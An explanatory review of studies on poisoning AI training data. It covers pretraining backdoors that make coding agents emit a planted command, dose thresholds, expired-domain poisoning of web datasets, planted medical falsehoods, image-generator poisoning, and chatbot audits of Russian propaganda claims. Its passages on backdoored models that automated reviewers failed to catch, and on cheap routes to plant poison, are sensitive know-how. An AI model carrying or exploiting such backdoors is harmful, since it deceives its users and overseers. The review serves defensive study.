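Average vulnerability rises with model size for both triggers, but the individual runs overlap. With the file-path trigger, all three of the largest agents were more vulnerable than any middle-sized one, but the worst-affected small agent was more vulnerable than the least-affected middle-sized one. With the rare string, the ranges for the 1.7-billion-parameter and 4-billion-parameter agents overlap too. The trend is therefore clearer for the file-path trigger, but three runs per size are too few to tell how steep it is. Agents trained without poison never produced the command.

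Post-training did not remove the backdoor. In the largest models, average Pass@32 for the file-path trigger rose from 30.2% after pretraining to 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues attribute the increase to the test format, because a model that has only been pretrained has not learned to respond to requests as an agent, so the test is unlikely to reveal the backdoor. The rate then changed little, to 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. For the rare string, reinforcement learning lowered Pass@32 from 13.8% to 10.5%.

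### Comparing the doses

Backdoor success grew with model size in Hu and colleagues' study but stayed level in Souly and colleagues' study, possibly because the designs differ. In the first study, every model got the same clean text and the same poison, so only model size varied. In the second, the poison stayed constant while larger models got more clean text. If larger models learn a backdoor more readily and extra clean text dilutes it, the two effects could roughly cancel in the second study. That would fit both results, although neither team tested this explanation with the other's backdoor.

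Hu and colleagues also used a much larger dose, 0.1% of 100 billion tokens. That is 100 million poisoned tokens, about 240 times the 420,000 that were enough to make a model produce gibberish. Their main result is therefore not evidence that 250 documents could take over an agent. The table below compares the doses, with token counts estimated from average document lengths where necessary.

| Study and backdoor | Poisoned tokens | Clean training text | Result |
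|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, gibberish | 100,000 | 100 billion tokens | No clear effect after post-training |
| Souly and colleagues, gibberish | 168,000 (100 documents) | 6–260 billion tokens | Failed |
| Souly and colleagues, gibberish | 420,000 (250 documents) | 6–260 billion tokens | Worked, before any post-training |
| Zhang and colleagues, gibberish | 1 million | 100 billion tokens | Worked after post-training |
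| Hu and colleagues, command, rare string, 4 billion parameters | 500,000 (2,500 documents) | 100 billion tokens | Pass@32 of 1.4% |
| Hu and colleagues, command, file path, 4 billion parameters | 50,000 (250 documents) | 100 billion tokens | Pass@32 of 0% |
| Hu and colleagues, command, file path, 4 billion parameters | 100 million | 100 billion tokens | Pass@32 of 92.7% |

Souly and colleagues place the threshold for gibberish output between 168,000 and 420,000 tokens, which lies inside the wider range found by Zhang and colleagues. This is only loose agreement, because one team tested models straight after pretraining and the other tested finished chatbots.

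At the lowest dose in the main agent series, 0.0005% of the data, the rare string triggered the command in at least one of 32 replies for 1.4% of prompts, a measure called Pass@32. Only 0.07% of individual replies contained the command, but the agent never produced it on the same tasks without the string, so the effect was probably real in that model. It is less certain that another model would show it, because the researchers trained only one agent at this dose. A second agent with 20 times as much poison had a lower Pass@32, 0.8%, which suggests that chance differences between runs were as large as the effect.

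Hu and colleagues also trained single models on smaller datasets matched to each model's size. All five runs with 250 poisoned documents scored 0%, including the file-path run in the table. However, these documents were short, and together held about an eighth as many tokens as the 250 that Souly and colleagues used. Three runs with 2,500 documents scored 0.1% or less.

Document count alone does not easily explain one result from this series. A 1.7-billion-parameter agent trained on 50,000 poisoned documents among 40 billion tokens had a Pass@32 of 20.8% with the rare string. Three agents of the same size trained on 500,000 poisoned documents among 100 billion tokens averaged 4.0%, with a maximum of 9.4%. The additional clean text may have diluted the backdoor, or the single 40-billion-token run may have been unusual.

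The file-path trigger was tested in the largest agent with 50,000 poisoned tokens, which had no effect, and with 100 million, which nearly always worked within 32 tries. The amount an attacker would need could be anywhere in that 2,000-fold range.

### Larger models, filtered data and subtler behaviour

The largest model in these experiments has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens. Vassilev and colleagues mention 11 trillion tokens, about 42 times as many, for a model with 520 billion parameters. If 420,000 poisoned tokens were still enough, they would make up about 0.000004% of that data. Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable as their own, since the attack success rate was still rising at 4 billion parameters.

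In other studies, model size had a less consistent effect. When Wan and colleagues made models misjudge the tone of a text, the 3-billion-parameter model made more than twice as many errors as the 770-million-parameter one. When they tried to worsen performance on every kind of task, the trigger lowered the 770-million-parameter model's scores by 36.9 points and an 11-billion-parameter model's by only 25.0. Zhang and colleagues found that larger models leaked more of their private instructions but saw no clear pattern for the other attacks. Across 22 models, Fu and colleagues found that vulnerability tended to rise with size in the Qwen-2.5 family and fall with size in Yi-1.5.

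These studies poisoned different stages of training and measured success differently, so an average across them would mean little. Still, their results make it unsafe to assume that a trend seen between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters continues in models a hundred times larger. Developers of large models also increasingly add a stage of high-quality data between pretraining and post-training, which Hu and colleagues did not include. Such a stage might reduce the risk, since clean training gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor, but these results don't show by how much.

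#### Poison that has to survive filtering

Both main experiments put the poisoned data straight into the training set, skipping the crawling and filtering that a real attacker's documents would have to get past. The figure of 250 is therefore the number of documents that reach the model, which may be far fewer than an attacker has to publish. If one in 100 got through, the attacker would have to publish about 25,000.

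Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, developed a method called HALFLIFE to estimate this survival. They applied it to public discussion sections, where outsiders can add text to websites they do not own, and concluded that these sections are a feasible route into pretraining data.

#### Behaviours that are harder to notice

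Gibberish, German text and a fixed command are all easy to recognise, but an attacker might prefer a chatbot that quietly recommends one brand or gets one fact wrong. The closest evidence from pretraining is the triggerless attack by Zhang and colleagues, which covered 50 product comparisons and 50 factual ones. The effect survived post-training when 0.1% of the pretraining data was poisoned. However, the researchers tested whether the model gave a higher probability to a sentence favouring the planted option than to one favouring the alternative. This test is more sensitive than checking whether the model writes the false claim itself. They also tested lower doses only for gibberish, so the minimum needed to plant a product preference or false fact is unknown.

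Fu and colleagues measured what models wrote, but they poisoned 3% of the preference data. Averaged over four names, the trigger made the chosen name appear in an extra 0.7% of replies from the most resistant model and an extra 81.9% from the most vulnerable. In a separate test with 5% poisoned data, helpfulness fell much more than honesty did. The amount of poisoned data an attacker needs therefore depends on the model and the kind of harm intended.

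Hu and colleagues leave open whether an agent could learn a backdoor that adapts to its surroundings, for instance by adding a different security flaw to each program it edits. That is a harder task than copying a memorised command, and their results cannot show how much poisoned data it would require.

### How much could an outsider plant?

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) gives the best-known price for poisoning a dataset. The paper examines image datasets made up of web links and captions, including LAION-400M, which has about 400 million entries. Some of the linked domain names had expired, so anyone could buy them and control the images at those links. At 2023 prices, controlling 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, cost no more than $60 a year.

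To see what such control could do, the researchers replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, in their own copy of the dataset and trained a model on it. The replacements changed how the model classified a chosen picture in 60% of attempts. In a different test, they made a safety filter wrongly label a chosen picture as unsafe in more than 90% of attempts. The researchers chose which images to replace based on their captions, from domains costing up to $1,000 in total, so the $60 price does not apply directly to this attack.

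It also doesn't carry over to language models, which learn from text. Zhang and colleagues start from an estimate by Carlini's team that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia just before the site saves one of its regular public copies. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the training data for the open model OLMo, so an attacker could alter about 0.27% of that data. In a 100-billion-token sample this would be 270 million tokens, more than twice the dose in the main agent experiment and over 600 times the dose that produced gibberish. Nobody has edited Wikipedia on that scale, and an attempt would be hard to hide from its volunteers, but an attacker who wanted only 420,000 tokens would need a tiny fraction of those edits.

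The attack on LAION was still at least partly possible when Carlini and colleagues revised their paper. Six of the ten datasets in the study had adopted the recommended integrity checks, but the revised paper lists LAION-400M and three datasets released after the paper's first version as having no such check for their images. Anyone who downloads the images now would be exposed unless the maintainers have since added a check. Developers using copies made before a domain changed hands would not be affected. The $60 figure is out of date because domain prices change and different names expire.

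Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that someone had already used the method. They compared images in two datasets with earlier versions and checked whether the domains had new owners. They found no malicious case, only harmless changes such as resized pictures and one domain that served advertisements.

### Filtering, clean training and detection

If a backdoor needs a roughly constant number of poisoned documents, a filter must leave fewer than that number in the training data. Suppose 100 surviving documents are too few to plant the backdoor, as in the gibberish experiment. The filter must then catch at least 60% of an attacker's documents if there are 250, 96% if there are 2,500, and 99.6% if there are 25,000.

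False alarms are less of a problem. A 260-billion-token dataset might contain 260 million documents of 1,000 tokens each. A filter that wrongly flagged 0.1% of them would discard 260,000 good documents, which a developer could easily spare. But that error rate would make the filter useless for finding the attacker, since someone would have to read about 1,000 flagged documents for every poisoned one.

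Wan and colleagues measured this trade-off in fine-tuning. They removed the examples that their model predicted worst, because they expected mislabelled poison to be hard to predict. Discarding 6.3% of the data removed half of the poison and cut the error rate on triggered texts from 92.8% to 35.2%, but it also lowered ordinary accuracy by 3 points. If they had used a model trained for six passes through the data instead of two, they would have had to discard 53.2% to remove half of the poison, because by then the model had learned the poisoned examples too.

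#### Clean post-training

Training on clean data after poisoning has produced very different results. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned their backdoored models on examples of answering German questions in English. About 100 examples reduced the attack success rate of the language-switching backdoor to below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 2,000 reduced it almost to zero in Pythia. This test favoured the defender because the examples directly opposed the planted behaviour, and a developer who does not know what the backdoor does cannot choose such examples on purpose.

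Ordinary safety training may still happen to counteract a backdoor. That could be why the backdoor for eliciting harmful answers did not survive in Zhang and colleagues' chatbots, while the one for producing gibberish did. Hu and colleagues also included safety examples in their post-training, but few if any would have taught the agent to distrust the planted command. Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) found in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* that reinforcement learning on clean data can even strengthen a backdoor that was almost inactive beforehand.

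#### Finding a backdoor in a finished model

Another option is to scan the model for the backdoor itself, for example by trying to reconstruct an unknown trigger or by comparing the model's internal patterns with those of clean models. Neither Souly and colleagues nor Hu and colleagues ran a scanner on their poisoned models, so their experiments don't show how often scanners would detect backdoors planted in pretraining.

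Lai and colleagues tested whether automatic reviewers would detect a backdoor from its effects. Their poisoned models sent users' questions to an outside server, and the reviewers checked samples of the models' behaviour during training. Meta's Llama Guard 3, a classifier for harmful content, flagged 13 of the 409 responses it checked, but none of those 13 involved the server. Claude Haiku, a general-purpose model, did little better. Even after the team refined its instructions, only one of its 22 alarms was correct.

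These results reflect the reviewers' instructions more than the limits of detection. Llama Guard screens for toxic or dangerous content, and contacting a server can be a normal part of an agent's work. Lai and colleagues think a person watching specifically for unusual tool use would probably have noticed. A precision of one in 22 also does not measure how many cases the auditor missed.

For agents, Hu and colleagues recommend checking each command before it runs. A developer could confine the agent to an isolated environment, allow only approved commands or ask a person to confirm risky ones. Hu and colleagues did not measure how well these safeguards work. Checking commands does not require knowing the trigger, because the malicious command has to appear before it can do damage. It would not protect against a chatbot that has learned to recommend the wrong printer.

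## How much does poisoned data lower a model's ordinary accuracy?

Poisoned data can make a model worse at everything or teach it a falsehood about one subject. Neither effect needs a trigger, so ordinary users may run into either. People who sabotage training data usually want general damage, but AI-generated text in the training data may cause it without any attacker. Like a backdoor, a falsehood about one subject may leave benchmark scores almost unchanged.

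### General damage and the poison rate

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, measured general damage by training matched language models. The models in each comparison had the same design, number of training tokens and training schedule, but some of them trained on partly poisoned text. The researchers then tested all of them on the same clean text and calculated the relative rise in perplexity:

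Δ = poisoned model's perplexity ÷ clean model's perplexity − 1

If the clean model has a perplexity of 20 and the poisoned one 21, Δ is 0.05, or 5%.

The models came in five sizes, from 135 million to 1.29 billion parameters, and trained on between 8.7 and 39.9 billion tokens. The poison consisted of invented chat exchanges in which the assistant replied with gibberish or, in separate runs, in French. The poison rates were higher than in backdoor studies because the researchers wanted to see overall quality fall. In every case the damage roughly followed a power law:

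Δ ≈ C × ε^a

Here ε is the poison rate, and C and a are constants fitted to the results. The exponent a determines how much a developer gains by cleaning the data. If a filter cuts the poison rate a hundredfold, the damage becomes 10,000 times smaller when a is 2, 100 times smaller when a is 1, and 10 times smaller when a is 0.5.

In the experiments, a was usually not a whole number, and it changed with model size and during training. It started near 1 in both smaller and larger models. As training went on, it fell in the smaller models, so the damage came to depend less on the poison rate, and it rose in the larger ones. At the end of training, both C and a were higher in larger models. A higher C means more damage at high poison rates, but a higher a means that the damage shrinks faster as the rate falls, so whether larger models are damaged more than smaller ones depends on the poison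 rate.

Some features of the design affect what Δ measures. Because the training budget was fixed, a poisoned model saw slightly less clean text than its counterpart, so even harmless filler would have raised its perplexity a little. Every poisoned exchange also contained the same trigger, which may have helped the models confine the gibberish to similar exchanges. Poison without a shared trigger could do more general damage. The comparison between model sizes is also imperfect, because the largest model trained on about twice as many tokens as the paper's own formula prescribes.

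### Why the exponent matters to theorists

A fractional exponent is surprising because simple theory predicts exactly 2. The clean loss, the error that training tries to reduce, is like the height of a smooth bowl with the fully trained model at the bottom. Poison pushes the model away from the bottom by a distance proportional to ε. Near the bottom, height grows with the square of the distance, so the damage grows with ε². Halder and colleagues prove that this holds for any sufficiently smooth model that starts from a well-defined optimum.

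Real training stops before the loss reaches its minimum. The loss still has a slope there, so a small change in the model's parameters changes the loss in proportion to ε, which gives an exponent of 1. To get a fractional exponent near an optimum, the researchers add heavy-tailed data, in which rare, extreme examples contain much of what the model can learn.

Suppose a learning method caps the influence of any one example at a level τ. A low cap throws away useful information from rare clean examples, and a high cap lets poisoned examples pull harder. If the error from lost information shrinks as τ^(−β) and the error from poison grows as ε × τ^γ, the two are equal when

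τ = ε^(−1/(β+γ))

Both errors are then proportional to ε^(β/(β+γ)). Damage grows with the square of the error, so

a = 2β ÷ (β + γ)

For example, a is 1.5 when β = 3 and γ = 1. If extreme examples are very rare, β is large and a returns to 2.

Language models have no such cap, but the researchers suggest that limited training time works like one. Models learn common patterns quickly and rare ones slowly, and longer training gives the poisoned data more time to affect the rare ones. The researchers found signs of the required heavy tail in a model with 168 million parameters trained on up to 3 billion tokens. They have not tested several of the other assumptions, and they had to assume that training happened to last about as long as the theory requires. They present the argument as one plausible mechanism.

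The fitted curve doesn't depend on this explanation being right. But it covers a limited range of poison rates, and over a narrow range, the sum of a linear and a squared term can look much like a single power law with an exponent between 1 and 2.

The curve was fitted at high poison rates, so it is weak evidence about the damage from very low rates, such as 0.001%. In a simplified regression model that the researchers solved exactly, one setting gave an exponent of 1 when clean data was plentiful, but 0.5 when the poison became rare before the clean data became plentiful. In the second case, each parameter had only a few clean examples, so a single poisoned one could outweigh them. The researchers warn that language models might also follow a different curve at very low poison rates.

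### False medical claims

Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, tested whether false medical articles would make a model give harmful advice. They used The Pile, a public collection of text for training language models. Most of its mentions of medical concepts come from the research databases PubMed Central and PubMed Abstracts, but a significant share comes from Common Crawl, where anyone can publish. The researchers classed Common Crawl as vulnerable, along with GitHub, Stack Exchange and YouTube subtitles. They classed Wikipedia as stable because volunteers police it, but noted that vandalism of obscure articles may go unnoticed.

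The researchers had an AI model write false articles about concepts in general medicine, medications and neurosurgery. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, they produced 150,000 articles within 24 hours. Every 50,000 cost under $100. The team mixed the articles into the training text at a chosen rate instead of publishing them online, so the experiment skipped crawling and filtering.

The researchers trained their own models, which were much smaller than GPT-4 and LLaMA 2, although their institution, NYU Langone, names those two as the targets. They trained one clean and six poisoned models with 1.3 billion parameters each on 31.4 billion tokens, and the poison rate in the six was 0.5% or 1%. The 150,000 poisoned articles averaged 600 tokens each, or about 90 million tokens in total. A poison rate of 1% required 314 million tokens, so the average article must have appeared at least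 three times in the training of those models. The team also trained models with 4 billion parameters on 104.7 billion tokens, and some of these had far less poison in their training data.

To measure harm, the researchers gave each model sentence openings that anybody might type about aspects of a medical concept, such as its symptoms, risks or treatment, and let the model continue. Human reviewers then judged whether hundreds of passages from the poisoned and clean models were harmful.

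The lowest dose with a statistically significant effect was 0.001% of the training tokens. At that dose, about one million tokens of vaccine misinformation, or 2,000 articles, "led to a 4.8 percent increase in harmful content", according to the paper as quoted by Futurism. The gibberish backdoor in Zhang and colleagues' experiments also worked at this dose.

The 4.8% could be a relative increase or a rise in percentage points. If 20% of the clean model's passages were harmful, a relative increase would bring the figure to about 21%, while a rise in percentage points would bring it to 24.8%. A rise in percentage points is more likely, because the reviewers read hundreds of passages, and confirming a change from 20% to 21% would take roughly 9,000 from each model. If so, the poison made about one extra passage in 21 harmful.

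#### Attempts to repair the poisoned model

Alber and colleagues then tried three common remedies. They added an instruction to follow the best medical evidence, supplied a relevant abstract from a collection of 23 million, and fine-tuned a more heavily poisoned model on 16,407 medical questions and answers. None significantly reduced the share of harmful passages.

This evidence is weaker than it seems. The models had never learned to follow instructions or make good use of supplied documents, so the first two remedies had little chance of working. The small sample could also have hidden a modest improvement. The researchers say that a model trained as an assistant might respond differently.

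### Why the medical benchmarks did not show the damage

The poisoned models did about as well as the clean ones on standard tests, including MedQA (1,273 test questions from medical licensing exams), MedMCQA (4,183 questions from entrance exams) and two tests of general language ability. Language models tend to favour answer options in certain positions, so the researchers averaged results over different orders of the options.

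Simple arithmetic can explain much of this. If a share s of the questions concerns the poisoned subject, and accuracy on those questions falls by d, then

fall in the overall score = s × d

Suppose 1% of MedQA's 1,273 questions, or about 13, are about vaccines, and poisoning lowers accuracy on them by 50 percentage points. The overall score would fall by half a point, well within the sampling error of nearly 3 points either way. Each model would have to answer about 77,000 questions before a half-point gap between two models exceeded the usual margin of error. If the test contained only vaccine questions, about 30 would be enough to detect a 50-point gap.

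Perplexity is also averaged over the whole test text, so damage confined to a small part of it has little effect on the score. If a subject makes up 0.01% of the text and poisoning doubles the model's perplexity there, overall perplexity rises by only about 0.007%.

The test format may matter too. On a multiple-choice test, the model chooses from a few options, whereas the reviewers judged text it had written freely. A model could still choose the right option but mention a false side effect in free text. Small models may also do so badly on medical exams that their scores have little room to fall.

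*Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* reports a similar result from a different kind of tampering. The researchers inserted false biomedical facts by changing 1.1% of a model's weights directly, rather than by poisoning its training data. They tested the method on 1,025 such facts, and the model still performed well on other biomedical tasks. A model can therefore score well on those tasks and still give false answers about the chosen facts, whether the falsehoods came from poisoned data or edited weights.

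### Checking the answers instead

Alber and colleagues also built a checker for what a model writes. GPT-4 first breaks a passage into simple statements that link two medical concepts, such as a drug and the disease it treats. The checker then looks for each statement in a knowledge graph, a database of 21,706 medical concepts and 416,302 relationships between them. It searches by meaning as well as exact wording, so "lung cancer" can match "lung carcinoma". The method requires no trigger or clean copy of the model.

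When judging whole passages, the checker flagged 91.9% of the harmful ones (its recall), and 80.3% of the passages it flagged were harmful (its precision). The F1 score, which combines recall and precision, was 85.7%, and overall accuracy was 78.1%. A later review, *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, gives the precision as 81.3%, but only 80.3% fits the F1 score.

These figures look less impressive once one works out how many of the test passages were harmful. Call that share H. The checker missed 8.1% of the harmful passages, which is 0.081H of all passages. With a precision of 80.3%, there were about 0.245 false alarms for every correct one, or 0.2255H. Together the two kinds of error made up the remaining 21.9%:

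0.081H + 0.2255H = 0.219

H ≈ 0.71

About 71% of the test passages were harmful and 29% were harmless. The checker wrongly flagged 16% of all passages, or about 56% of the harmless ones. A checker that flagged everything would have had an F1 score of 83%.

In normal use, far fewer passages are likely to be harmful. If 50 in 1,000 were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, the checker would catch 46 of them and raise about 536 false alarms, so only 8% of its alarms would be correct.

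Gaps in the database probably explain many of the false alarms, since the checker treats a true statement as false if it cannot find it. When the team used another database, UMLS, which contained only about 11% of the true relationships in the test, recall rose to 94.5% but accuracy fell to 69.9%. A more complete database could make the checker more practical, though someone would have to update it as medicine changes. For now, the checker seems better suited to choosing passages for a person to review than to blocking answers automatically.

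### Image generators

Poisoned data can also damage an image generator's output for only certain subjects. *Nightshade* (2023) introduced a tool that slightly alters images so that a model trained on enough of them learns the wrong content for a particular prompt. Artists have used it to discourage companies from training on their work without permission.

The researchers tested whether a developer could filter out the altered images. One filter removed images that were unusually hard for the model to learn. It caught 47% of the poisoned images but also removed 10% of the clean ones, because ordinary web images vary so much that many of them are hard to learn too. Another filter scored how well each image matched its caption. The alterations had little effect on that score, because the models that calculate it are more sensitive to a picture's general content than to fine detail.

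Detection has improved greatly since then. In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) built a detector specifically for such protective changes. According to the University of Cambridge, it recognised Nightshade images with 99.98% accuracy and could remove the changes. The early results are therefore weak evidence of how well Nightshade would work against a developer who uses such a detector. However, cleaning an image does not repair a model that has already trained on it, and a detector built for one tool may not recognise images altered by another.

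#### Changing which features appear together

A subtler attack changes how often two features appear together. In *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning*, Mohus, Li and Yang (2025) swapped images in a training set so that the features became linked, without changing how common each one was.

One example uses CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs with labels such as "male" and "high cheekbones". Originally, about 31% of the men and 55% of the women had high cheekbones. The strongest version of the attack raised the men's share to 100% and lowered the women's to about 6%. The total numbers of men and of faces with high cheekbones did not change, so checking each label separately would not reveal the attack.

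The researchers trained ten clean and ten poisoned models for each of several combinations of generator, dataset and feature pair. They measured the link between the two features in each pair with a correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no link. From clean to poisoned models, the coefficient for gender and cheekbones rose from −0.135 to 0.440 in one type of generator and from −0.063 to 0.161 in another. In photographs of food, the coefficient for vanilla extract and baking soda rose from 0 to 0.275, but the one for olive oil and eggs barely changed.

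The standard image-quality score, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), was nearly the same for clean and poisoned models, so it did not reveal the attack. FID measures how much a set of generated images differs statistically from a set of reference images. Mohus and colleagues used each model's own training set as the reference, so the reference images for a poisoned model were poisoned too. A model that copied the false link perfectly would therefore get an excellent score. They chose this comparison because a developer unaware of the poison would make it too. A comparison with clean images might have revealed some of the change.

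The evidence that individual features stayed equally common is also weaker than it appears. In one comparison of 20 models, the share of generated faces with high cheekbones ranged from 6% to 51%. The difference between the clean and poisoned groups was not statistically significant, but with so much variation the test could have missed a fairly large shift.

This attack needs far more poisoned data than the others. The cheekbone example replaced 58% of the training images. In a separate series with another feature pair, the effect became statistically significant only when the attacker controlled more than about 10% of the data. Few outsiders could control that much of a web-scale dataset. An attacker could more plausibly do so in a small specialised collection, such as a set of medical images, especially if they publish it themselves.

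### What a benchmark score can reveal about poisoning

A benchmark is most useful for detecting general damage when the tester also has a clean model trained in the same way. Even small differences in perplexity can then indicate damage, provided they are larger than the differences between training runs. Developers can sometimes make this comparison on small models. Someone who downloads a finished model has only its score, and a low score could equally come from poor data, a short training run or a weak design.

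A good accuracy score limits how widespread the damage from poisoning can be. If a tester would notice a drop of 1 percentage point and sees none, poisoning cannot have made the model fail on much more than 1% of the questions it would otherwise have got right. But the model could fail on every question about one vaccine and stay within that limit. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* concludes that benchmark performance alone cannot be a primary safety signal, and recommends testing for planted misinformation and checking answers against medical databases.

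A few dozen questions can reveal a large drop in a model's accuracy on a single subject, but it is hard to choose which subjects to test. A hospital could write questions about vaccines, common drugs and the operations it performs, and would probably find a serious falsehood about any of them. It would still miss a falsehood about a drug it hadn't thought to include.

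## How often do deployed chatbots repeat false claims planted on the web?

In published tests, the share of chatbot answers that repeat false claims planted on the web ranges from 5% to about a third. The tests used different claims, question wording and scoring rules, so no single figure describes chatbots in general. Outsiders also cannot inspect the training data of the deployed chatbots tested, which makes it hard to tell how a false claim got into an answer.

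### Training, retrieval or the question itself

A false answer can come from training, retrieval, or the user's question. If the question assumes that a false claim is true, a chatbot may accept the claim even if it was in neither the training data nor the retrieved text.

An auditor could separate these causes by asking the same questions with web search on and off. A false answer that appears only with search on probably comes from a retrieved page. One that remains with search off comes from the model's weights or the wording of the question. To tell those two apart, the auditor could also test false claims that nobody has published. If a chatbot with search off accepts 12% of planted claims and 10% of similar unpublished ones, training on the planted pages would explain only about 2 of the 12 percentage points.

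Dates can help too, since a model cannot have learned a claim that first appeared after its developer stopped collecting training data. Checking the pages a chatbot cites is less conclusive. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) mentions a study of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, in which the cited pages failed to support about one in nine factual claims. Even when a cited page contains the claim, the model may have learned it earlier from another source.

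None of the audits below reports a comparison with search switched off or with unpublished claims, so their figures may combine all three causes.

### NewsGuard's audit of the Pravda network

The best-known figure comes from NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims. It also sells AI developers a product for blocking such claims, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. In March 2025 it tested chatbots on claims spread by the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators in dozens of languages.

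The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, estimated that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. Hardly anyone reads them, and one of its English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month. Based on this low traffic, the nonprofit suspected that the network's real audience was AI models, and called the tactic "LLM grooming". NewsGuard also quotes John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, who said that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". But the French agency Viginum traced the network to a web company in Crimea owned by someone other than Dougan.

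NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) reports a test of ten chatbots on 15 false claims. Analysts gave each chatbot three prompts per claim, which produced 450 answers. The "innocent" prompt was a neutral question about the claim, the "leading" prompt assumed the claim was true, and the "malign" prompt was meant to elicit misinformation. The chatbots repeated the false claim in 33.55% of answers, refuted it in 48.22% and gave no real answer in 18.22%.

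Only 56 of the 450 answers linked to Pravda articles containing false claims, and some of those answers refuted the claim. The chatbots repeated a false claim in 151 answers (33.55%), so at least 95 of those had no such link. Two of the chatbots never cite sources, which explains some of the missing links. Other answers may have drawn on the state media and commentators that the network copies. The audit is good evidence that chatbots repeated Russian false claims, but weaker evidence that the Pravda network caused them to.

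### A much lower figure

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) ran their own test a few weeks later and published it in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review as *LLMs grooming or data voids?* They asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions, in four separate sessions per chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported the false claim and 34 (8%) linked to a Pravda site. Only four answers did both.

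The researchers attribute the Pravda links to data voids, topics that reliable sources hardly cover. They asked three questions about widely debunked claims, such as whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine, and none of the answers linked to Pravda. The links appeared in answers to questions about obscure details, such as biological laboratories in Armenia. The researchers argue that if the network had influenced chatbots broadly, its pages would have turned up for all kinds of questions.

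This pattern is based on less evidence than the total of 416 answers suggests, because all 34 links came from five of the 52 pairings of a chatbot with a question. Copilot produced 28 of the links in reply to four questions, and on three of those it linked to Pravda all eight times. Grok produced the other six, all on one question. A different set of 13 questions could have given a quite different total.

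Counting links also cannot show what a model learned in training, because a model does not normally keep a record of which pages its information came from. Seventeen of the 21 false answers had no Pravda link. Alyukov and colleagues think it unlikely that the chatbots made these claims up, since several gave the same false answer to the same question, but they did not test this.

The two explanations are more compatible than the dispute suggests. Chatbots are most likely to repeat a planted claim when few other pages contradict it. NewsGuard's own editor for AI and foreign influence makes this argument in *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025). She reports that chatbots did well on the massacre in Bucha, which news organisations had covered thoroughly, and badly on an invented Danish pilot whom Russian media had declared dead. Other testers found that chatbots cited Pravda especially often in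 Gaelic, Finnish and the Scandinavian languages, where it competes with fewer reliable sources. The Harvard study counts against the idea that publishing millions of articles is enough to sway chatbots on well-covered topics.

### Why the two studies disagree

A third of NewsGuard's prompts were malign, and the Harvard study had none. The published total does not show how much this difference affected the results. If all 150 answers to malign prompts repeated the false claim, only one of the 300 answers to other prompts did, and if none of the 150 did, the rate for other prompts was 50%. NewsGuard's published examples rule out the one-in-300 case, because six chatbots repeated a false claim in reply to a single leading question.

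That question was "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" There was no ban, because Donald Trump's social network had never been available in Ukraine. Alyukov and colleagues changed the question to "Did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" and asked for a yes or no, followed by an explanation and sources. The new wording prompts the chatbot to check whether the ban happened instead of giving a reason for it. People who have already heard a false story may well ask the original, leading question, so a realistic test needs both versions.

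The reported rate also depends on how answers are scored. NewsGuard counts an answer as misinformation if the chatbot repeats the claim and adds at most a caution. Alyukov and colleagues criticise the company for mixing up answers that repeat a claim with answers that flag it as disinformation, but under NewsGuard's published rules, an answer that calls the claim misinformation counts as a debunk. The dispute is therefore over answers that repeat a claim with a caution but don't call it misinformation.

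In an earlier NewsGuard audit, chatbots repeated the false claim outright in 152 of 570 answers (26.7%) and with a disclaimer in 29 more, bringing the total to 31.8%, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Leading AI chatbots spread Russian disinformation narratives, new research shows*. If the share with disclaimers was similar in 2025, disclaimers explain only a small part of the gap between 33% and 5%.

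The reported failure rate depends on how non-answers are counted. In its June 2025 round, NewsGuard (2025) recorded 94 false answers, 38 non-answers and 198 debunks. It reported a "fail rate" of 40%, which counts non-answers as failures, but chatbots repeated a false claim in only 28.5% of the 330 responses. Excluding non-answers gives 94 out of 292, or 32%.

The choice of chatbots probably contributed too. NewsGuard tested six that the Harvard study left out, including Perplexity and Inflection's Pi. Mezha reports that these two had the highest rates in NewsGuard's August 2025 audit, with Perplexity at 47% and Pi at 57%. Nobody has published a test that applies both sets of prompts and both scoring rules to the same chatbots on the same day, so how much each difference contributed is unknown.

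### Newer audits

Several companies appear to have reacted to the Pravda audit. Sadeghi writes that by May 2025 some chatbots had stopped citing the network but were repeating the same kind of claims from other Russian propaganda sites. The Decoder reports that Copilot stopped quoting Pravda directly in March 2025 and later cited the network's posts on the Russian social platform VK. Copilot cannot have stopped completely, because Alyukov and colleagues recorded all 28 of its Pravda links on 22 April.

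NewsGuard also regularly audits chatbots on false news claims of every kind. The chatbots repeated 18% of these claims in August 2024 and 35% a year later. Sadeghi told Mezha that live web search caused the increase, because chatbots that used to decline questions about recent events now answered them from whatever the search returned. Answering more questions could also raise the number of correct answers. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports a rate of just over 28% for January 2026. The claims change with each audit, so a rise or fall in the rate may partly reflect how hard that audit's claims were.

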